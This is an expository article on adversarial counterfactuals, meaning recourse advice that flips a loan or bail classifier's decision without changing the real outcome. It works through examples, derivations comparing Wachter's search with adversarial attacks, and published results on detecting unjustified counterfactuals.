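# Adversarial counterfactuals: suggested changes that flip a classifier's decision but not the real outcome, and how to detect them

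## How a decision can change while the outcome does not

In machine learning, a counterfactual is a modified version of an input that changes a model's decision. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, a counterfactual is a similar application that the model would approve, such as one from the same person with a higher income or for a smaller sum. Researchers proposed counterfactuals to explain automated decisions, and they now also serve as advice to people a model has rejected. An applicant who follows this advice can get the loan and still be just as likely to default as before, which is hard to see when the loan is approved.

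A counterfactual is adversarial if it flips the decision because the model makes an error on the new input, while the real chance of the outcome stays the same. The decision can also change without the outcome because the feature that the person changes may be correlated with repayment in the bank's records without causing it. On the day of the decision, both cases look the same as advice that works.

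### What a classifier estimates

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. A lender builds one from records of past loans. Each record holds the features of the application (income, amount, term, other debts, perhaps an address) and the class, repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the program until its output fits these records. *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024) uses x for the features and M(x) for the class probabilities that the classifier assigns to them. For a loan, the probability of repayment is enough, and this is the model score. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The lender in the example below approves every application that scores 0.50 or more.

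The score M(x) estimates the true class probability y(x), which is the share of all real applicants with features x who repay. This share does not depend on the model. It is rarely 0 or 1, because people with identical application forms can later have different circumstances, such as losing a job or getting a raise. A classifier is accurate to the extent that M(x) is close to y(x) for the applications it actually receives.

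A bank can compute M(x) for any application, including one that nobody has submitted, but it can only estimate y(x) from past borrowers whose features were at or near x. If there were few such borrowers, the estimate is unreliable.

### Counterfactuals as explanation and as advice

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the idea of explaining a decision by a counterfactual in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a rejected applicant learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter et al. wanted the change to be as small as possible, a condition they took from the philosophers' notion of the closest possible world. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses almost the same definition, in which a counterfactual is the closest point that flips the prediction.

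Wachter and colleagues noted that such a statement describes the system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". In their example, someone trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. They would trust that person less under another star sign, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. A counterfactual that rests on a model error is therefore still correct as an explanation of the decision. The bank's engineers may even find it useful, since it points them to a fault.

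The problem arises with recourse, which is a counterfactual offered to a person as advice on how to get a better decision. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), counterfactuals have become almost the only method for producing such advice. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the example of Alice. A bank refuses her a mortgage and advises her to raise her income by $10,000 or get a master's degree. Useful recourse leaves out what she cannot change, such as her age, but it is usually still the nearest input with a better decision. Alice may spend years on a degree because of this advice, and she is unlikely to read it as a statement about the bank's software.

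### Adversarial examples and brittleness

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described how a change to an image that the eye hardly notices makes a network give the wrong answer. The usual illustration, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly until someone alters the pixels very slightly.

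A classifier is brittle if it is accurate on ordinary data but tends to err on slightly altered inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers with very good test results are not learning "the true underlying concepts" behind the correct label, and that simple linear models have the same problem as deep networks.

Credit models have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) explain that small, targeted changes to an application can exploit the shape of the boundary between approval and rejection. Training pulls M(x) towards y(x) where past applications were plentiful. Elsewhere, little data constrains the score, so it can be high where real repayment is low. A test on ordinary loans will tend to miss this because few of them fall in those regions.

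In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A counterfactual is the closest input that receives a different decision, whether or not that decision is correct. Freiesleben gives the example of a classifier of handwritten digits that always gives the correct label. It still has counterfactuals, since for an image of a 3 there is a similar-looking image of a real 9, but it has no adversarial examples.

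Whether a counterfactual is adversarial depends on a fact outside the model. With digits, a person can usually check by looking at the image. A loan application has no visible true label, and even a repaid loan is little evidence about a group in which three in ten borrowers repay anyway. The definition for loans therefore has to use probabilities. A counterfactual is adversarial if it moves the model's score across the threshold without changing the applicant's true probability of repaying.

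### One applicant and three changes

The table below follows one applicant whom the lender has rejected. All its figures are invented. The currency is the old German mark.

| Application | Model score | True class probability at these features | Probability after acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.30 | no action |
| Change A: halve the loan | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Change B: trim the loan by a few marks, into a region where the model errs | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
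| Change C: give a mailing address in a rich district | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the chance that this person will repay after making the change. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, write it as P(Y^post = 1 | do(a), x^pre), where x^pre is the person's features before the change, do(a) means carrying out the action a, and Y^post is the outcome afterwards. The middle column describes other people who already have the new features, for whatever reason.

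Write x′ for the changed application and p for the probability after acting. The distance between what the score suggests and what will happen to this borrower then splits into two parts:

M(x′) − p = [M(x′) − y(x′)] + [y(x′) − p]

The difference M(x′) − y(x′) is a model error, because the classifier misjudges people with these features. The difference y(x′) − p is a causal error, which arises when acquiring a feature does not give a person the same outcome as people who already had it.

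For change A the model error is 0.02 and the causal error is zero. Smaller instalments are easier to pay, so the change is an improvement, meaning that it raises the applicant's chance of the good outcome itself. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) measures improvement as the expected outcome after the change minus the expected outcome before, which here is 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48.

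Change B has a model error of 0.55 and no causal error. A few marks don't affect anyone's ability to repay, and people who ask for exactly that sum repay no more often than the applicant would have before the change. Change B is therefore the adversarial counterfactual. It alters the same feature as change A, the size of the loan, which does affect repayment, so a rule that allowed advice only on causes of repayment would still allow it. Friedbaum and colleagues stress that a change can exploit a classifier's brittleness whether or not the feature has a causal link to the outcome.

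For change C, the classifier's score of 0.75 is within 0.01 of the actual repayment rate among people with such an address, but the causal error is 0.44. Friedbaum and colleagues use a similar case, in which an applicant rents a P.O. box in a wealthy neighbourhood. Residents there repay more often for reasons the form may not record, such as savings or family money, and renting the box gives the applicant none of these. Gaming means changing a feature that predicts the outcome without causing it, so that the decision changes but the outcome does not. It need not involve bad faith, since an applicant may be following the bank's advice.

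A better model of the existing data would not help with change C. Even a classifier with no error would score it 0.74, and the lender would still approve. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) notes that the relation between features and outcome can also shift once people respond to advice, if unobserved features account for part of the causal effect.

Past records alone may not show whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled people may contribute more, or contributing may make people skilled. Either could explain a correlation between the two, but only in the second case does an applicant become a better engineer by contributing more.

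### Who bears the cost

Suppose a hundred people like the applicant each make the same change. After change A, about 78 of them repay, close to the 80 that the scores imply. After either change B or change C, only about 30 repay, although the scores imply 85 for B and 75 for C.

About seventy borrowers in each of the bad cases get a loan they cannot repay, and many of them would have been better off if the lender had refused them. The lender loses money on these loans. If it set the interest rate by the score, it also charged for a default risk of 15 or 25 per cent when the real risk was 70 per cent. Niewzwaag and colleagues list such mispricing and the disadvantage to honest borrowers among the consequences of a credit model that people can manipulate.

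If a lender advises applicants to make change C and guarantees approval to everyone who does, it has entered what König and colleagues call a "binding commitment to misclassification". Without a guarantee, applicants may make the change, reapply, and find that the lender's model is now different.

These changes also affect later applicants, because lenders refit their models. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. As more people do this, the model becomes less accurate and the lender has to redesign it, so the old advice stops working. Someone who followed that advice in good faith can then be rejected again, a danger that *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) also describes. *Algorithmic Recourse Under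 Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) points out that even if the model stays the same, advice that many people follow can move the acceptance threshold when they compete for limited resources. If the lender has a limited amount to lend, an applicant with an accurate score of 0.70 can lose a loan to someone with a mistaken score of 0.85.

### Why validity counts all three as successes

Validity is the property that a counterfactual receives the desired decision from the model. Researchers usually report it as a success rate. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, a benchmark that covers 27 recourse methods, define it as

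V = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = y*]

where N is the number of cases, f(x′ᵢ) is the model's decision on the i-th counterfactual and y* is the desired class. (This y* is a label and has nothing to do with the true class probability.) The bracket counts 1 if the decision is the desired one and 0 otherwise. Changes A, B and C score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, all above the threshold, so V = 3/3 = 1. By the probability after acting, only change A would have counted.

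The benchmark's other standard measures do not fix this, because none of them includes the real outcome. Proximity is the distance between the original and the counterfactual, sparsity is the number of features changed, plausibility is the distance to the nearest training cases, and runtime is how long the computation takes. Change B beats change A on proximity, because it changes the loan by a few marks instead of halving it, and the two tie on sparsity. Plausibility might expose change B if it landed far from any past application, but it stays within a few marks of an ordinary one. A lender who went by the score and the size of the change would recommend change B.

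Leaving out the outcome is practical because a computer can return the model's decision at once, whereas learning the outcome of a loan takes years and requires somebody to make the suggested change first.

Requiring validity can also rule out advice that helps. Friedbaum and colleagues mention a treatment that raises a cancer patient's chance of survival from 15 to 40 per cent. The treatment is plainly worth having, but it is not a valid counterfactual because the predicted class stays the same. A change that took the loan applicant from 0.30 to 0.45 would be invalid for the same reason, although it would help the applicant more than either B or C.

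## Counterfactual search and adversarial attacks compared on lending and criminal justice data

The formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed for finding counterfactuals uses only the model's score and the size of the change, both of which favour change B. Researchers who attack classifiers use almost the same formula to find adversarial examples. On bail and income data, the two kinds of search often change the same features by similar amounts.

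### The formula and its first use

To find a counterfactual x′ for a person with features x, Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the two records. λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to the distance moved. With a small λ, the best solution stays close to x and misses the target, so the user raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough. Any program that can train the classifier can also run this search, by adjusting the input instead of the model's weights. The formula does not include the true outcome.

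Wachter and colleagues recommended calculating d by dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which measures how widely the feature varies in the data, and adding up the absolute values. The division makes changes in income and age comparable. Adding absolute values instead of squares usually leaves most features unchanged, which keeps the advice short.

DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2016), already looked for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attacks mostly make tiny changes to many pixels, while a useful explanation changes a few features. Attacks also seem to produce images slightly outside the "space of real-images", whereas a counterfactual should describe a possible world.

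Because of this problem, they wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images and similarly complex data. They gave no such warning about tables, the kind of data lenders hold, and both of their demonstrations use small tables.

One of these demonstrations shows that a search on tabular data can also return impossible values. The data describe law students by race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the model predicts their first-year grades. With a plain squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1, the search changed the grade average instead. One student with a 2.7 would have needed an 8.4 to reach an average prediction, on a scale that ends at about 4. Another student's grade average went from 3.7 to −1.6.

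Rescaling the distance brought the grades back into the normal range. For a second data set, on diabetes, Wachter and colleagues kept every feature within the range found in the training data. Neither fix checks whether the model is right at the new point. A grade average of 8.4 is an obvious mistake, but an equally wrong prediction for a student with a 3.1 average would be hard to notice.

### Attacks on tables

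Freiesleben describes several deliberate attacks on tabular models. Ballet and colleagues (2019) asked experts which features they considered irrelevant to a decision and used the answers to build changes that an expert would hardly notice. Cartella and colleagues (2021) extended the method to fraud detection, adding constraints to keep the altered records realistic. Hashemi and Fathi (2020) looked for realistic but misclassified counterfactuals to find weak points in credit scorecards. Attacks on simpler models are older, and Freiesleben cites work from 2004 that covers logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring.

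His example is an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. Having few features in a table therefore does not protect the model from someone who wants to deceive it. An honest search on an applicant's behalf might still avoid the points that an attacker would find. Testing this requires comparing the results of both kinds of search for the same people.

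### The linear case

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, made this comparison. They began with the simplest model, in which the features add up to a raw score

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature. The model then converts the raw score into a probability. A raw score of 0 corresponds to 0.50 and a raw score of −2 to about 0.12.

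Pawelczyk and colleagues apply the weight λ to the distance instead of to the penalty for missing the target s, so they minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′). This is the same search with the weight inverted. They also repeat Wachter's instruction to increase λ until the search reaches the target, but in their version λ has to decrease.

Let δ be the change from x to x′, and let m = s − f(x) be the missing score. A change δ adds w·δ to the raw score. With the squared Euclidean distance, the quantity to minimise is

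(w·δ − m)² + λ|δ|²

Any part of δ at right angles to w makes the change longer without affecting the score. The best change therefore points along w and has the form δ = t·w for some number t. Inserting this gives

(t|w|² − m)² + λt²|w|²

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = m/(λ + |w|²), and so

δ = m·w / (λ + |w|²)

The new raw score misses the target by mλ/(λ + |w|²). This shortfall disappears only as λ approaches 0, where the step becomes m·w/|w|².

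DeepFool uses the step −f(x)·w/|w|². When the target s is 0, the boundary between the two classes, m equals −f(x) and the two steps are identical. For a nonlinear model, DeepFool approximates the model as linear at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the class changes.

If w = (3, 4), the raw score is −2 and the target is 0, then m = 2 and |w|² = 9 + 16 = 25.

| λ | Step δ | New raw score |
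|---|---|---|
| 25 | (0.12, 0.16) | −1 |
| 25/24 | (0.2304, 0.3072) | −0.08 |
| 0.01 | (0.2399, 0.3199) | −0.0008 |
| approaching 0 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0 |

The DeepFool step is also (0.24, 0.32). It adds 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2 to the raw score, exactly the missing amount.

Another well-known attack, by Carlini and Wagner (2017), minimises c·ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′), where ℓ is a penalty that stays positive until the model assigns the new class and c is its weight. For the linear model, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the step c·w. With c = m/|w|² = 0.08, the step is again (0.24, 0.32). A larger c gives the same step, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and going further would only add distance.

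The second row of the table comes from an error in an earlier version of the paper, in which Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) stated that the counterfactual and the attack coincide exactly when λ = |w|²/(|w|² − 1). In the example, this gives λ = 25/24, and the resulting step stops short of the boundary. The value does not follow from their formula for δ, because they dropped a factor of 1/λ when simplifying it in the appendix. The stated value would also be negative whenever |w|² is below 1, which would make the search favour longer changes over shorter ones.

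The published version replaces this value with the condition that λ approaches 0, and the main result still holds. In Wachter's form of the search, the user keeps raising the weight on the penalty for missing the target, which has the same effect as lowering λ here. Ordinary use of the method therefore moves it towards the case where it matches the attack.

For other values of λ, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived an upper limit on the distance between the two results. The limit is lower for people whose score is already near the target, so the methods should agree most for applicants the lender only just rejected. No pair of results in the experiments exceeded the limit, but this is weak evidence of similarity, and less informative than the direct comparisons, because the limit can be very loose. In the example with λ = 0.01 and c = 0.08, the counterfactual and the Carlini-Wagner result are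 0.00016 apart, while the limit is about 1,000.

### Results on bail, income and credit data

Pawelczyk and colleagues used three data sets. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants released on bail, and the model predicts whether to release a defendant. Adult covers 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 80 per cent of the records, then searched for changes that would turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones for people in the remaining 20 per cent. The models were right in 83 to 85 per cent of cases on Adult and COMPAS, but only 71 or 72 per cent on German Credit.

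Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared two methods that rely on a generative model, which learns to produce new records resembling the real ones. The model here is an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a record into a short code and whose decoder turns a code back into a record. To keep its suggestions realistic, the counterfactual method C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change to the code that produces a record with a different decision. The natural adversarial example attack (NAE), by Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018), searches codes in the same way to produce attacks that look natural. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two methods minimise the same quantity if they share a generative model and are allowed to change every feature.

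To compare the results for each person, they ranked the features by how the counterfactual search changed them and did the same for the attack. They then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the averages for the neural networks.

| Attack | COMPAS, Wachter's search | COMPAS, C-CHVAE | Adult, Wachter's search | Adult, C-CHVAE |
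|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The agreement depends on the search technique. Wachter's search, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool all follow the model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, and they agree with correlations of 0.92 or more. C-CHVAE and NAE both search the codes of a generative model, and their correlations are 0.98 or more. Methods that use different techniques correlate at only 0.63 to 0.74. Wachter's search is therefore closer in method to DeepFool, an attack, than DeepFool is to NAE, another attack. Logistic regression on the Adult data shows the same pattern less strongly, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for methods that share a technique and 0.80 to 0.86 for methods that don't.

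Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured the share of people for whom the two altered records were nearly the same. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1. At the strictest of their three thresholds, two records matched if they differed by less than about 2 per cent of a feature's range on average. For logistic regression, Wachter's search agreed with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner more often than with NAE. On artificial data with two features, Wachter's search and DeepFool produced exactly the same points.

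Some of this agreement comes from the experimental set-up. NAE used the same autoencoder as C-CHVAE, so their near-perfect correlation is unsurprising. Every feature was allowed to change, although real recourse would exclude changes to age or race. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used Euclidean distance throughout, instead of the weighted absolute distance that Wachter and colleagues had recommended.

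Using a different distance changes the results of both counterfactual searches and adversarial attacks, but it does not distinguish one from the other. In the two-feature example, minimising the sum of absolute changes gives the step (0, 0.5) instead of (0.24, 0.32), because changing only the feature with the larger weight requires the smallest total change. An attacker who used the same distance would also arrive at (0, 0.5). Freiesleben notes that researchers have used distances of this kind both for short explanations and for inconspicuous attacks.

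The study's most serious gap is that it did not establish the true class of any altered record. It counted a record as an adversarial example because DeepFool had produced it. A correlation of 0.97 therefore can't show what share of counterfactuals are adversarial. The same correlation could occur if Wachter's search suggested changes that didn't affect the real outcome, or if DeepFool's changes did affect it. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals "are tricking their own models". Their measurements make the question reasonable, but answering it would require data on real outcomes.

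### Why classifiers are brittle

How often a search returns a bad suggestion depends on how often the model errs on slightly altered inputs. Freiesleben, who reviews the main explanations for such errors, calls their cause "extremely controversial".

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear way many models add up their inputs. Many changes, each too small to notice, can then have a large combined effect. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, every weight is 0.1, and the raw score has to rise by 2. Changing n features by ε each adds 0.1 × n × ε to the score. An image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a change of 0.026 per pixel is enough. With twenty features, each would have to change by 1, its whole range.

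This is a reason to expect models of tabular data to be less vulnerable than image models, but only if the weights are of similar size. A model with a few features may give some of them large weights, and a small change to one of those features is then enough to flip the decision. Freiesleben also reports that Tanay and Griffin (2016) showed linearity to be neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples.

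Another explanation is that adversarial examples lie where there is no data. Szegedy and colleagues thought they lie in improbable regions that neither the training set nor the test set covers, while Tanay and Griffin place them just outside the real data, near a tilted decision boundary. Freiesleben uses these ideas to explain why counterfactual searches on images so often return adversarial examples. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input that the model assigns to another class is therefore probably in a region where the model had no training data and is unreliable. This input can still look like a real image, and Freiesleben regards such realistic inputs as the dangerous ones.

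He expects the problem to be smaller with tabular data, because the features depend on each other in simpler ways and the models often extrapolate better. Counterfactual methods also tend to change few features, which he thinks often preserves the relations between them, and many add constraints that keep the result close to the data. These reasons are plausible, but he gives no measurements for them. Changing few features can also break a relation. For example, if a suggestion doubles a person's income but leaves their occupation and working hours unchanged, the result may describe hardly anyone in the records.

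Ilyas and colleagues (2019), by contrast, found that models learn features that do predict the class, even though people don't recognise them and a slight alteration can change them. In lending, such a feature could be the exact sum requested. Suppose people who ask for 4,870 marks have copied the figure from a seller's invoice, and people who plan this carefully repay more often. A model could then learn to score uneven sums higher. An applicant who changed a request for 5,000 marks to 4,870 would gain the higher score without having planned anything. This would be gaming, since the model's predictions are accurate for the people who usually ask for such sums.

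Better training against one of these causes may leave the others in place. Credit models still have the problem, and Niewzwaag and colleagues still treated small manipulations of applications as a threat in 2026. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only logistic regression and a network with three small hidden layers, so their experiments cannot show how severe the problem is in current systems. Many lenders use ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so gradient-based attacks do not work on them directly.

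### Two accounts of the difference

A counterfactual and an adversarial example can come from the same calculation, yet one seems helpful and the other looks like a fault. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the changed features mean to people.

They reject both differences that Wachter and colleagues proposed between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. If the distance function separated the two, an attack that changed very little would be an explanation. But Su and colleagues made a network misclassify images in most cases by altering a single pixel, a change that is sparse and easy to see but explains nothing. Adversarial images also aren't confined to impossible worlds, since they can mislead a classifier even after someone prints them and photographs them with a poor camera.

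The important difference for Browne and Swift is that income or body mass index means something to the person who receives the explanation, whereas the redness of one pixel does not. A counterfactual about race or gender is informative for the same reason, even if it only gives people grounds to disregard the decision. For images, they imagine an explanation based on the network's internal units, for example that the network would have labelled a picture "car" instead of "building" if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They add that many units have no clear meaning, and that researchers found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

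This is a good account of what makes an explanation understandable, but it doesn't test whether following advice will help. Everyone understands what it means to borrow a few marks less, yet an applicant who makes change B is still as likely to default as before.

Browne and Swift leave out the true class because, they write, when an institution uses predictions to make decisions about loans, jobs or bail, there is "no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". This is correct for loan approval, which the lender's model decides, but not for repayment. The borrower either pays the instalments or doesn't, and the model's score doesn't give them the money to pay.

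For Freiesleben, the main difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is that an adversarial example must be misclassified relative to its true class. He also notes a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different decision, while an adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance ε. An attacker may prefer a more distant example because it is more likely to work on other models too.

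He requires a counterfactual to be the closest input that gets a different decision, because a larger change can mislead. Suppose a higher salary alone would get a woman the loan, and the bank tells her that a man with that salary would have got it. The statement is true of the model, but it makes her gender look like a reason for the rejection. An adversarial example doesn't have to be the closest input, because an attacker isn't trying to explain the decision. The model can be right about the closest input and wrong about one slightly further away, so not every adversarial example is a counterfactual.

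Freiesleben argues against Browne and Swift that if only the meaning of the features mattered, people attacking tabular models could have used existing counterfactual methods, whereas Ballet and colleagues developed a new one. He also points to researchers who produced meaningful counterfactuals for images without first finding meaningful units inside the network. The argument about Ballet is not very strong, because researchers may develop a new method for many reasons, and the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that existing methods would often have found similar changes. His example of the perfect digit classifier is a better argument, because it shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples cannot be the same concept.

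Freiesleben's criterion is the relevant one for recourse, because an applicant needs to know whether the model classifies the changed application correctly. The criterion is hard to apply because, as he admits, true labels are expensive or unknown, and his definition does not cover unrealistic inputs that have no true label. He suggests treating an adversarial example as a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the prediction. This could identify the applicant with the invented pets, but it would miss change B, because the size of a loan does affect repayment.

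### Why the search cannot certify its own result

Attack methods do not check for misclassification either. Freiesleben notes that with images they mostly achieve it by accident. An attacker makes a change too small to see and assumes that a picture of a panda still shows a panda. This assumption is not safe for a loan application, where a small change may exploit an error in the model or may actually change whether the applicant can afford the instalments.

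Two hypothetical banks have identical records and therefore identical models. Both reject an applicant with a raw score of −2, which means a 12 per cent chance of repaying, and this estimate is correct at both banks. At each bank, the search returns the step (0.24, 0.32), which raises the model's estimate to 50 per cent. People with the new features repay half the time at one bank but only 12 per cent of the time at the other. The records don't show this difference because neither bank has ever lent to such people.

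The step is good advice at the first bank, provided that the applicant who takes it becomes like the people who already have those features. At the second bank it is an adversarial counterfactual. Nothing computed from the model and the distance can separate the two cases, because both are the same at each bank, so another optimiser would not help. A higher target score would not help either, since a model can be wrong by a wide margin, and change B scores 0.85 while change A scores only 0.80. The search ignores one warning in the records, that no past borrower resembles the person the step describes.

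## Counterfactuals in regions that no training case supports

A bank that still has its training records can check whether any past borrower supports a counterfactual. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed a test for this in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, to separate decisions based on training data from what they call artifacts. An artifact can arise because the model had to give an answer where it had no data, or because it isn't robust and creates odd regions among the data it has. They give the example of a physician whose diagnostic program explains a result using a patient unlike any existing medical case.

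Two classifiers trained on two features of Iris, a standard data set of flower measurements, illustrate artifacts. A random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, placed a small square of one class inside the region of another. A support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, made doubtful decisions in a corner far from the training data. Both classified 78 per cent of the test flowers correctly.

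### A path to a real case

A simple check is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the same class. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, divide this distance by the distance from that training case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one flower, counterfactuals from two methods scored 0.82 and 12.98, making the second an extreme outlier. But a counterfactual can be close to a real case of its class and still be separated from it by a strip of the other class, so they added a second condition.

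A counterfactual e is justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case a that the model correctly puts in the same class, and the path never crosses the decision boundary. Formally, there must be a continuous function h with h(0) = a, h(1) = e and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t between 0 and 1. For a loan, it must be possible to gradually adjust the amount, term and income in the suggested application until it matches the application of a borrower in the training data who repaid, with the model approving every application on the way.

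Because a computer can't check every point on a path, Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points e₀, e₁, …, e_N. The chain starts at the counterfactual and ends at the training case, every step is shorter than a chosen length ε, and the model gives every point the same class. The points in between don't have to be real cases. If ε is too large, a step can jump over an area that the model classifies differently. With ε = 0.1, for example, a step can cross a strip of rejections 0.05 wide, so an isolated region appears connected to the training case.

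### The search around one applicant

The first procedure, Local Risk Assessment, estimates how common unjustified counterfactuals are around a case x. If x is a rejected applicant, the procedure finds a₀, the nearest past borrower who repaid and whom the model approves. It then draws a ball around x that reaches as far as a₀. This borrower's application is a justified counterfactual, so a search for a closer one can stay inside the ball.

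The procedure next samples n points uniformly from the ball, keeps those that the model approves and adds a₀. It groups these points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins neighbouring points. The setting minPts, the number of points within ε of each other needed to form a cluster, is 2, so two points share a cluster exactly when a chain of these points connects them, each within ε of the next. All points in the same cluster as a₀ are therefore justified.

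Laugel and colleagues calculate ε from the sample:

ε = maxᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

ε is the distance from the most isolated sampled point to its nearest neighbour. A single stray point can make ε far too large, so the procedure is run several times.

The other clusters may still connect to a real case by a path that leaves the ball. To check this, the procedure takes a₁, the next nearest borrower of the same kind, and samples points in the shell around the applicant between the distances of a₀ and a₁. If a cluster extends through the new points to a₁, it is justified. The procedure keeps adding shells until every cluster has reached a training case or stopped growing. Clusters that stop growing are unjustified, and so are any still growing when the training cases run out.

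Let n_J and n_U be the numbers of justified and unjustified points in the original ball. The procedure gives two scores:

S = 1 if n_U > 0, otherwise 0

R = n_U / (n_U + n_J)

If the model approves 400 of the sampled applications and 60 of them are unjustified, then S = 1 and R = 0.15.

Laugel and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on half-moons, an artificial data set with two features in which each class forms a crescent. They used a deliberately simple random forest with three trees. The forest classified 98 per cent of the test points correctly, but near one blue point the procedure found a square region that the forest labels red but contains no red training cases. A counterfactual search starting from that point could end in this square.

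### Results on five combinations of data and classifier

For the main experiment, Laugel and colleagues trained forests of 200 trees on four data sets, including Boston housing data and ProPublica's data on whether defendants reoffend. They also trained a support vector machine on the Boston data. The table gives the averages over the test cases, with ten runs for each.

| Data and classifier | Cases with unjustified points nearby (S) | Average unjustified share (R) |
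|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | unclear |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Boston, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

The paper gives the Iris value of R as 0.05 in a column of percentages, but this may be a fraction, which would make the share 5 per cent.

R is more informative than S, because a single unjustified point among thousands is enough to make S = 1. R also varies greatly between cases, with a standard deviation of 30.8 percentage points for recidivism. Laugel and colleagues suspect that cases far from the decision boundary are at greater risk because the procedure searches a larger ball around them.

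The Boston results suggest that the choice of classifier matters, since the forest's R is more than twice the support vector machine's. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues also conclude in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (2019) that the learning algorithm has a large effect. Overfitting, where a model follows the peculiarities of its training data too closely, can contribute. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel and colleagues trained a support vector machine on two features of Iris with the regularisation parameter set to 50, and 17.8 per cent of the counterfactuals were unconnected to any training case. They attribute this to strong regularisation, but in the usual software a high value of this parameter weakens regularisation and lets the model follow the training data more closely. Accuracy was also lower than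 with the default setting (73 instead of 80 per cent), which fits overfitting better.

### Whether existing methods return unjustified counterfactuals

A second procedure, Vulnerability Evaluation, checks the counterfactuals that existing methods produce. It centers a ball on the counterfactual instead of the original case and extends it to the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the counterfactual's class. It then uses the same clustering and widening shells to look for a connection. Laugel and colleagues applied this procedure only to cases where R was at least 0.25.

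They tested three methods. Growing Spheres, which they had developed, looks for the nearest input with a different decision. HCLS looks for the input with the highest score for the desired class within a maximum distance. LORE, which they modified to return counterfactuals instead of rules, changes as few features as possible. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that were justified.

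| Data and classifier | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Half-moons, random forest | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Boston, support vector machine | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| Boston, random forest | 86 | 84 | 100 |
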